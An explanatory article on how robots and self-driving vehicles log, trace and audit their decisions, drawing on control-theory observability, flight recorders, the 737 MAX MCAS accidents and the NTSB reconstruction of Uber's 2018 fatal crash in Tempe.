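# Logging, tracing and auditing the decisions of robots and self-driving vehicles

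## What it means to log, trace and audit a machine's decision

An embodied AI system senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a vehicle or robot. Self-driving taxis are the most familiar kind. Others include warehouse robots that move goods, four-legged robots that inspect oil refineries and robots that assist in surgery. When one of these machines injures someone or behaves unexpectedly, people want to know what happened and why, and they may not want to rely on the manufacturer's account. Researchers, lawyers and regulators therefore demand that no one deploy such a system unless it keeps records that let an outsider trace its decisions to their causes.

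A log is a time-stamped record of inputs, internal states, commands or events. A trace is a set of linked records that lets a reader follow an action back to the inputs, software version and steps that produced it. In an audit, someone other than the system's operator or maker checks records against a stated standard. A company's review of its own logs after an accident, however careful, is not an audit in this sense.

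A wheeled robot is carrying boxes along a warehouse aisle when a worker steps out from between two shelves, and the robot stops a metre short of her. Its log might contain the time and the entry "wheel speed zero". A trace would connect that entry to the command that stopped the wheels, the program that issued the command, and the camera image the program was processing. An auditor could then compare the trace with a standard, such as a site rule that robots keep at least one metre away from people.

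### Observability

How much an auditor can learn about a system depends on its observability, the degree to which someone can infer what happens inside it from its outputs and records. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. There, a system's state is the set of numbers that determines how it will move next, and the state is observable if someone can work it out by watching the outputs over time. According to the engineering association IEEE, Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in 1960 as the counterpart of controllability, which concerns whether inputs can steer a system into any state.

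Suppose the state of the robot in the aisle consists of its distance *d* to the worker and the speed *v* at which it approaches her, and that *v* is briefly constant. Over each interval Δt, the distance shrinks by *v*Δt. If the only output is a distance reading, one reading doesn't give the speed, but two do: *v* = (d₀ − d₁)/Δt. The state is therefore observable. If the only output is a speed reading, no number of readings gives the distance, because a robot one metre away and a robot ten metres away produce the same output when they move at the same speed.

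In a linear system with *n* state variables, the measurements determine the state exactly when the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of one another, have rank *n*. Here A is the matrix for the change of state and C is the matrix for the measurement. With two state variables, the distance sensor passes this test because its rows, (1, 0) and (1, −Δt), have rank two, while the speed sensor fails because it gives (0, 1) twice, which has rank one.

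Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is completely observable and completely controllable. Two systems can therefore produce the same output for every input and still differ internally.

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to an open-source toolkit for monitoring programs, describes it as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. In Kalman's definition, the sensors are fixed and a system is either observable or not. Programmers can add outputs when they cannot answer a question, and OpenTelemetry considers a program to have enough when developers can investigate a fault without adding more. The primer also says that logs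 alone are not enough, because a single line usually lacks context, such as which part of the program made the call. A trace supplies that context by nesting "spans", each covering one unit of work. For the robot, the spans might be the image capture, the model's computation, a safety check and the wheel command.

### Three routes from sensors to motion

The records a machine can keep depend on how it gets from its sensors to its motors. A modular system has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and people can read the intermediate results. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, also counts sensing as the first module. In the aisle, the camera and laser scanner produce an image and a cloud of distance points. The perception module turns these into an entry such as "person, 2.4 metres ahead". The prediction module calculates that she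 will probably still be there in two seconds. The planning module picks a path that ends a metre in front of her, and the control module converts the path into wheel speeds.

Each hand-over is a natural place to keep a record, and if the robot had hit the worker, investigators could have used those records to look for the module that went wrong. But Kapse notes that object detection typically passes on only a box and a class label, so the planner never receives the rest of the scene, and that an error in one module spreads to the modules after it. Modular designs still dominate in practice across robotics, including agile flight, driving and legged walking, according to *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on vision-based control.

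In an end-to-end system, one learned model turns sensor data into actions or a planned path. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989. It fed a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and an 8-by-32 laser range image into a small neural network with 29 hidden units, whose output set how sharply to turn. A warehouse robot built this way would take in the image and output decreasing wheel speeds. Nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers the model computes in between, and no log entry reads "person". Kapse complains that users of such systems cannot trace a bad decision back to its cause.

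A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned model that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes its operation as a = H(F(x)). Here x is the input, such as images, the instruction and the vehicle's speed, F is a vision-language model that merges the input into one internal representation, and H is an "action head" that converts this into an action. The action may be a list of points to drive through, speed and curvature over time, values for steering, throttle and brake, or a phrase such as "turn left". Many VLAs are thus end-to-end systems with a language input. In what Hu and colleagues call dual systems, the language model supplies only guidance, sometimes in words, and a separate planner works out the motion. This restores one hand-over between components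 that people may be able to read.

### What counts as one decision

"Decision" here means only that the machine made one movement rather than another. In a modular system, the obvious unit of decision is one planning cycle, and the decision to stop is the first cycle whose plan has the machine stopping before it reaches the worker. An end-to-end system like ALVINN doesn't produce a plan. It issues one command per image, so the stop is a series of commands, each for a slightly lower speed than the last.

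The unit is harder to define for VLAs because one call to the model usually produces a "chunk" of future actions, and the robot carries out only some of them before a newer chunk replaces the rest. In an example from *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts ten actions and the robot executes five. Chunks are used because the models are too slow to compute each action separately. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a call takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors in a robot's joints need a new target at least 50 times a second. The drawback is that the model gets no new observations while the robot executes the chunk. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on a computer made for robots. The models produced 5 to 50 actions per call, and calls took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. At the test's rate of 20 actions a second,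 one call covers 0.25 to 2.5 seconds of movement.

So a VLA robot that halts in front of a worker may have halted for quite different reasons:

- The model received an image with the worker in it and produced wheel speeds that fall to zero.
- The halt belonged to an older chunk, which the model had computed before she stepped out.
- The robot was waiting. In synchronous execution, which Wen and colleagues describe as a common arrangement, the robot holds its position during every model call.
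- The supply of actions ran out. The controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) pauses the robot when this happens, until a usable chunk arrives.
- A separate safety layer overruled the model.

A bystander could not tell these apart, and only in the first did the model respond to the worker at all.

Even a command that did come from the model, such as a wheel speed, may depend on several images, because some robots average the overlapping predictions of successive chunks and others compute each new chunk so that it continues the actions already under way. The images are also slightly out of date. Wen and colleagues give the average age of the image behind an action as (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where H is the number of actions executed per chunk and L is the length of a model call in steps. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a call of 100 milliseconds,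 the average age is four steps, or 200 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 28 centimetres.

For a VLA, a usable unit is one model call plus the schedule that determined which of its actions reached the motors. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes governing a wider unit, the complete loop of perception, decision and action, when AI moves equipment or patients in hospitals.

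### The four audit questions

An auditor who arrives after the robot has stopped can put four questions to the records:

1. What happened?
2. What did the machine take in and put out?
3. Can someone reproduce that output?
4. Why did the machine produce it?

The first requires the least data. Position, speed and time are enough to establish that the robot stopped a metre from the worker at a certain second. A camera on the warehouse wall might also show this.

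The second requires records from inside the machine: the image, the instruction, the robot's speed, the model's output and the commands that reached the wheels. These records must be linked so that an auditor can tell which image led to which command, and whether the robot was responding to the worker or the queue was empty.

For the third question, the auditor attempts a replay, running the same software on the recorded inputs to reproduce the output. This requires the exact software version and, for many VLAs, the random noise the model started from. Models that use flow matching, a method that refines random noise into a movement, start each chunk from a fresh random draw, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes. Unless the recorder kept that draw, or the seed that generates it, the replayed robot may brake differently. The record should also include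 timing, because delays can affect whether a robot succeeds. In one simulated task with a target moving at 10 centimetres a second, Wen and colleagues found that a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%.

A successful replay doesn't answer the fourth question, which requires a faithful explanation, one that names what actually caused the output rather than one that only sounds right. The auditor could erase the worker from the image and run the model again. If the robot now drives on, something in that part of the image mattered, but it could have been her orange vest, and then the robot might not stop for a colleague in grey. A modular system's log gives part of the explanation, since it shows that the perception module reported a person, and the planner stops for people. But if the perception module is itself a neural network, the auditor still has to explain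 why it reported a person. In an end-to-end system, the auditor has to explain the whole route from image to wheels. The maker can copy out every number in the network as it runs, so little is hidden in Kalman's sense, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents that work in software, lists similar questions for an auditor: what the agent exchanged with other systems, whether anyone can re-run the episode months later, and what changed between two runs. It adds the question of whether the record can be trusted, which applies to all four questions above. One safeguard is a tamper-evident log, which makes any later change or deletion detectable.

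### Who makes the demand, and why

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents includes auditability among its ten principles: "an agent's decisions and actions must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Under this principle, developers should log inputs, calls to other tools, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and those who deploy the agent should protect the logs against tampering. The principle covers AI agents in general, most of which have no body. It is somewhat weaker than a demand for audit by outsiders, because "authorised parties" could include the operator's own staff. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) applies the idea to robots and specifies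 independent investigators. It proposes measuring how well these investigators can trace an action to sensor evidence, reconstruct the decision and follow the sequence of events without gaps.

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* is more concrete about what the record may need to hold. Applied to the robot in the aisle, its list reads:

- sensor state: the camera image and laser scan at the time
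- model and controller versions: exactly which software was running
- proposed action: the wheel speeds that the model put forward
- safety-layer decision: whether a separate check let them through
- actuator command: what the motors in fact received
- intervention: whether a person pressed the stop button
- system response: how the robot then moved

Separate entries for the proposal and the check are useful because both can fail for the same reason. If both rely on one camera and a pallet blocks its view, the check may only confirm the model's mistake. The list would give an auditor the answers to the first two audit questions and part of the information needed for the third, but it doesn't record why the model proposed the action.

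Investigators need such records to find causes, and the records also help establish liability. Stanford Law School points out that a single robot may combine the work of a simulation provider, a model developer, an integrator, a hardware manufacturer and an operator, each of whom could blame the others. The answer to the second audit question would often settle such a dispute by showing whose component issued the command. Preventing a repeat can also require knowing why the component issued it, because the right repair depends on the reason. For prevention, records of near misses are as valuable as records of accidents, since they expose a hazard before it injures anyone. Liu and Liu want forensic records to serve "safety learning and fair accountability", in proportion to the risk.

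Records may also help people trust a robot. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) argue in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour before they can use it, and that a good average is not enough. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99% of them still makes 100 mistakes daily. If a robot stops near a worker in a warehouse aisle, a record could show whether it stopped because she was there or because it had run out of instructions, which would help her predict what it will do the next time they meet.

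## Flight recorders and the audit trails of other safety-critical industries

Airliners have carried crash-protected recorders since the 1960s, and investigators have decades of practice in finding and reading them. People who want robots to keep records often use these devices as a model, and one proposed recorder for robots is called the "ethical black box".

A large airliner has two "black boxes", which are painted orange so that searchers can spot them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes them in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and the cockpit voice recorder stores radio transmissions and the sounds in the cockpit.

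### What the recorders store

*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, lists 91 parameters for flight recorders to capture. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88. Boeing 737s must also record the last three, which concern the rudder system, because rudder faults caused two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994. The recorders on those aircraft captured only 5 and 13 parameters, and neither recorded rudder position. The NTSB took more than four years to explain the second crash.

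The list has separate entries for the pilot's control inputs, the state of the autopilot and the position of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. An investigator can therefore check whether a surface moved and whether a pilot had asked for the movement. The sampling rate varies with how fast a quantity can change. These are some of the intervals for newer aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012):

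| Parameter | Seconds between samples |
|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration | 0.125 |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 0.25 |
| Angle of attack | 0.5 |
| Pitch trim position | 1 |
| Autopilot on or off | 1 |
| Latitude and longitude | 4 |

A channel sampled once per second would record only one in 20 actions of a robot that acts 20 times a second. The data takes up little space. A recorder that stores 1,024 values of 12 bits every second, a common format, fills about 138 megabytes in the 25 hours that the rule requires it to keep. The airline must also maintain the documentation needed to convert the raw values into feet, knots and degrees.

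A flight recorder's memory has to survive a crash. Curtiss-Wright's *How do Flight Recorders Survive Aircraft Accidents?*, a page by a recorder manufacturer, lists the tests in ED-112A, a standard from EUROCAE, the European aviation equipment body. The recorder must withstand 3,400 times the acceleration of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds. If the deceleration were constant, that would stop an object travelling at 780 kilometres an hour within about 70 centimetres. Testers also drop a 227-kilogram weight with a contact point 6 millimetres wide onto the recorder from three metres, and expose the recorder to a fire of 1,100 °C for an hour. The current edition of the standard, *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023), also covers cockpit images and digital messages.

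Airlines use a different device, the quick access recorder, to learn from flights that end safely. It records much the same data as a flight data recorder, often with more parameters, but has no crash protection. It stores the data on a removable card or sends it to the airline after landing. Software searches the data for events such as hard landings or approaches that were too fast, so that the airline can change its training or procedures before someone is hurt. European rules require such a flight data monitoring programme for some large aeroplanes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) amended its guidance on these rules in its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025).

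### Lost, overwritten and unpowered recorders

Investigators do not always get a recording. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board, and searchers had still not found its recorders ten years later. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and its recorders lay at a depth of about 3,900 metres for almost two years. Until a search team raised them, investigators had little more than a few automatic maintenance messages, which pointed to a problem with the airspeed readings.

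Recorders can also lose power. When a Jeju Air 737 crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people, both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, leaving no record of the most important minutes. Newer voice recorders have a battery so that they can keep recording if the power fails.

More often, the recording is gone by the time anyone asks for it. Voice recorders run in a loop, and for years US rules required them to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft stayed in service, so the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation by the time the airline understood how serious the event was. The flight data survived, but the NTSB had no direct evidence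 of what the pilots saw and decided.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events with overwritten voice recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more since. It raises the minimum recording time on new aircraft to 25 hours. Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already comply, and smaller aircraft have until 2027 or 2029, depending on their weight. A separate law gives operators until May 2030 to refit existing airliners. Europe has required 25 hours on new aircraft above 27 tonnes since 2021. The main objection to the US rule was privacy. The longer recording adds little to the price of a new aircraft, no more than about $5,209 by the FAA's estimate.

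### The institution around the device

Thirty-seven commenters on the FAA's proposal raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions feared that employers or prosecutors would search a day's worth of conversation for faults, and some thought that crews would then talk less openly, which would be dangerous. The FAA answered that its regulations forbid it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but conceded that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder once investigators have returned it.

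Aviation protects cockpit recordings because it separates finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. The investigating body must be independent, and it normally publishes a final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board may publish a transcript of a cockpit recording, but US law bars it from releasing the audio, and courts may not admit the board's conclusions about probable cause as evidence in a suit for damages.

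This comes close to an audit, except that investigators rely on the manufacturer to help interpret the data, because its engineers know the aircraft best. The NTSB formally admits manufacturers and airlines as "parties" to an investigation, but writes the analysis and conclusions itself.

Engineers produce another set of records for certification, before the aircraft carries passengers. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for flight software, the maker writes down what the software must do, breaks this into detailed requirements, and links each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An auditor can follow the links in both directions. If a line of code serves no requirement, the maker has to justify it or remove it.

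The amount of work depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program moves the tail trim only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. Four tests are enough to show this. In the first, all three conditions hold and the trim should move. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the trim should stay where it is.

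### The 737 MAX

That example resembles a real program. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Searchers recovered the Lion Air flight data recorder within days. The aircraft's left sensor for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) repeatedly pushed the nose down without their command. They trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times before losing control.

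The data answered the first two audit questions: what happened, and what the machine took in and put out. Investigators could also say why the stabiliser moved, because Boeing's engineers had written the rule for it. The software was called MCAS, and its purpose was to make the MAX handle like older 737s when the nose was high. Its logic was short:

- If the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle of attack is above a threshold, move the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, for at most 2.5 degrees.
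- If the pilot uses the trim switches, stop.
- If the angle of attack is still too high five seconds after the pilot lets go, start again.

The recorder had stored repeated nose-down movements, which the pilots interrupted and which then started again. MCAS would produce this pattern from a false high angle-of-attack reading. Each full nose-down movement takes a little over nine seconds. MCAS read only one of the two sensors, and on that flight it was the faulty one.

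The Ethiopian recorder showed a similar sequence, with the left sensor jumping to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. It also showed a nose-down command that the stabiliser did not follow. Investigators inferred that the crew had cut the power to the trim motor. They could make this inference only because the recorder stored the command and the stabiliser's position separately.

Ethiopian investigators attributed the bad sensor readings to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The recorder couldn't settle this because it stored only the sensor's output. There was no video from either cockpit, and the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that cameras would have been extremely helpful in establishing what both crews did. The FAA has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost among its reasons.

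Traceability did not prevent the accidents either. MCAS did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong. The *Seattle Times* also reported in March 2019 that Boeing had raised the limit for a single stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during flight tests, but that the safety analysis it had given the FAA still contained the lower figure. After the accidents, engineers could see from the written rule what to change. The revised software compares the two sensors, does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, and moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.

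### If the control law had been learned

If Boeing had instead trained a neural network on data from thousands of flights to trim the aircraft, the recorder would have shown the same faulty sensor and nose-down movements. Investigators would therefore have had the same answers to the first two questions.

The third question, whether someone can reproduce the output, would have been harder to answer. MCAS depended on so few inputs that two samples a second were enough to recognise its behaviour. A network might respond to dozens of inputs and to small changes between samples, all of which would have to be recorded for a replay.

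With a complete recording, investigators could feed the network the reading from the right-hand sensor and see whether it still pushed the nose down. Like erasing the worker from the warehouse robot's image, this would test only one combination of inputs, whereas the written rule covers every combination of flaps, autopilot and angle of attack. Repairing the network would also be less certain, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. An engineer can add a comparison of two sensors to a written rule without changing the rest.

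A manufacturer could avoid part of this problem by putting a conventional program between the network and the stabiliser to enforce a written limit on how far the network can move it. An auditor could trace that limit to a requirement, even though it would still be unclear why the network produced a given movement.

Existing certification methods don't carry over well to the neural network itself. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that people cannot interpret a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so engineers cannot link individual weights to requirements. Test coverage also loses its value. Incomplete coverage in ordinary software reveals code that no test has run, but every input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.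 The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from an agreed route to approval.

### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Under Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, a company that wants approval for an AI-based system should provide the means to record the data "necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour of the AI-based system". For accident investigations, the data must be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication between the system and its human user broke down. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that holds its data for long periods without power. The company must also supply tools for converting the recordings into a form people can read.

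For routine monitoring, the recordings must show when and how badly the system deviated from its expected behaviour. The system should also check whether its inputs lie within the conditions its designers planned for, estimate the confidence of its output, and record both results. In the case of MCAS, an input check might have flagged the angle-of-attack reading of 74.5 degrees as implausible.

These objectives cover the first two audit questions thoroughly. They do not explicitly require that an investigator be able to re-run the model, but EASA's other requirements help with that. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants the model on the aircraft to be static and version-controlled, with documentation that traces each version back through training to the raw data. An auditor could then establish which data the network was trained on, but not which of those data led to a particular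 output.

EASA is more tentative on the fourth question, why the system produced its output. The company must identify who needs explanations, including safety investigators, and document methods for providing them. The paper gives saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, as an illustrative example, and describes explainability as an area of current research. According to the paper, even a careful development process may not make the inside of a neural network sufficiently transparent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight isn't possible.

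At first, the agency will accept only machine-learning models trained on labelled examples before deployment, and none in level A or B software. The FAA has started with individual projects involving even less critical software. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D because a bad suggestion would have only a minor effect.

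A draft industry standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is similarly cautious. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the gap the standard is meant to fill: the low-level design of a learned model comes from a machine and cannot be traced directly to functional requirements the way conventional source code can. The draft covers the same kind of training as EASA's initial policy and stops at level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee drafting the standard was aiming to publish in June 2026. A second issue is planned to cover other methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

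A limit at level C is sound only if the hazard rating behind it is correct. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to level C, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, as with most driverless cars and many robots. The agency is also turning its guidance into regulation. According to EASA (2026), it published a first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said this second proposal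 would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

### Trains, ships and drug factories

Other industries have adapted the flight recorder to their own machines. Cars have event data recorders, which store data from the few seconds around a crash, and UN rules require a separate recorder, the DSSAD, in vehicles that drive themselves. In the United States, trains that run faster than 30 miles an hour need a lead locomotive with an event recorder that keeps the last 48 hours of data such as speed, throttle position and braking. When an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, the recorder showed that the driver had accelerated to 106 miles an hour before a curve with a limit of 50. The recorder couldn't show why, but the NTSB concluded that he had probably lost track of where he was after listening to radio messages about another train. Since 2023,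 US rules have called for cameras in the cabs of passenger locomotives.

Large ships carry voyage data recorders, which store position, speed, radar images, conversations on the bridge, orders to the rudder and engine, and the responses to those orders. Recorders installed since July 2014 keep 48 hours of data in each of two protected capsules, one of which floats free if the ship sinks, and 30 days on a separate drive inside the ship. When the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, its recorder stopped storing data from the ship's systems for about a minute, but the microphones had backup power and kept working. Investigators eventually traced the blackout to a loose wire by examining the ship's electrical equipment.

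In 21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug manufacturers and other companies it regulates to keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every entry or action that creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change may not hide the earlier value. If a laboratory analyst corrects a purity measurement from 97.1% to 99.2% and the batch then passes, an inspector can see both figures, who made the change and when. Part 11 does not require the analyst to give a reason, although the corresponding European guidelines do.

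An audit trail of this kind would show that a mixing tank overheated only if someone or something had entered the temperature. A flight recorder stores the aircraft's movements but not the history of the software that controls them. If an engineer retrained a robot's network on Monday and the robot hit someone on Tuesday, a recorder modelled on the flight data recorder would show the collision but not the retraining, which would be in an audit trail like the drug manufacturer's.

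## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a crash reconstructed from a modular system's log

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with eight radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An employee, the "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit her.

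Uber's modular system recorded movements and commands, as a flight recorder does. It also recorded the label that the perception module gave each object and the path that the prediction module predicted for it. The NTSB used these labels and paths to work out why the car did not brake.

### The last six seconds

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median and the car was about 107 metres away. The system could label an object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, gives this timeline:

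| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary | None |
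| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

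The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan that the software had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. Someone with only the speed column might conclude instead that it had started braking for Herzberg.

### Why the system kept starting again

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

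Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so after most changes the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of its predictions put her in front of the car.

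The positions and lane widths in the report imply that she walked roughly 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 metres a second. When she entered the left lane, 3.9 seconds before the impact, she had about 6 metres left to walk, which would take a little under four seconds at that speed. A straight line through her earlier positions would therefore have predicted the collision, however the software classified her. Labelling errors are common in such systems, and tracking is useful partly because it works without a correct label. But keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough, because the software's prediction also depended on the goal it assigned her.

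The design also made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crossing. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian there. It could still predict that the person would cross if it classified them as a pedestrian long enough to measure their speed, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

By the time the software detected an emergency, its limits prevented it from stopping the car. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increase the braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over. It didn't alert her at the start of this delay. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms could cause unnecessary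 extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled more than 18 metres during the delay.

Afterwards the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking couldn't prevent it, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds just to reach the permitted maximum.

### Evidence from outside the driving log

The driving log showed that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, but not why she reacted so late. A separate camera facing her showed that she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account was playing a television programme throughout the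 trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash, and it named the actual operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The front camera's video was poor evidence of what a person could have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to contradict the NTSB's findings, but investigators at the site found that visibility was much better than the video suggested. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards the site at the same time of night, with an officer standing near Herzberg's path, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres away.

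Other evidence came from company documents and interviews. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that Uber's self-driving group had no separate operational safety division and no formal safety plan. The group trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, even though its software made no allowance for them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the autumn of 2017, the group had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

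The camera facing the operator was there to detect phone use, so Uber could have discovered it earlier. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers checking such videos caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. But managers checked infrequently, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos before the crash. Uber couldn't document how often managers checked, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation.

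Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour. In a test that required no access to Uber's software, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

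The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. In *What's my role?*, Ryan et al. (2024) tried to map responsibility for each failure but had to treat Uber as a single actor, because public material does not name the people behind the company's decisions. The log made it possible to trace the missing brake command to a design rule, but not to the person who approved that rule.

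### The four audit questions

The records fully show what happened in the crash. Volvo's built-in modules also recorded the car's movements, storing between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and investigators found that this data agreed with Uber's.

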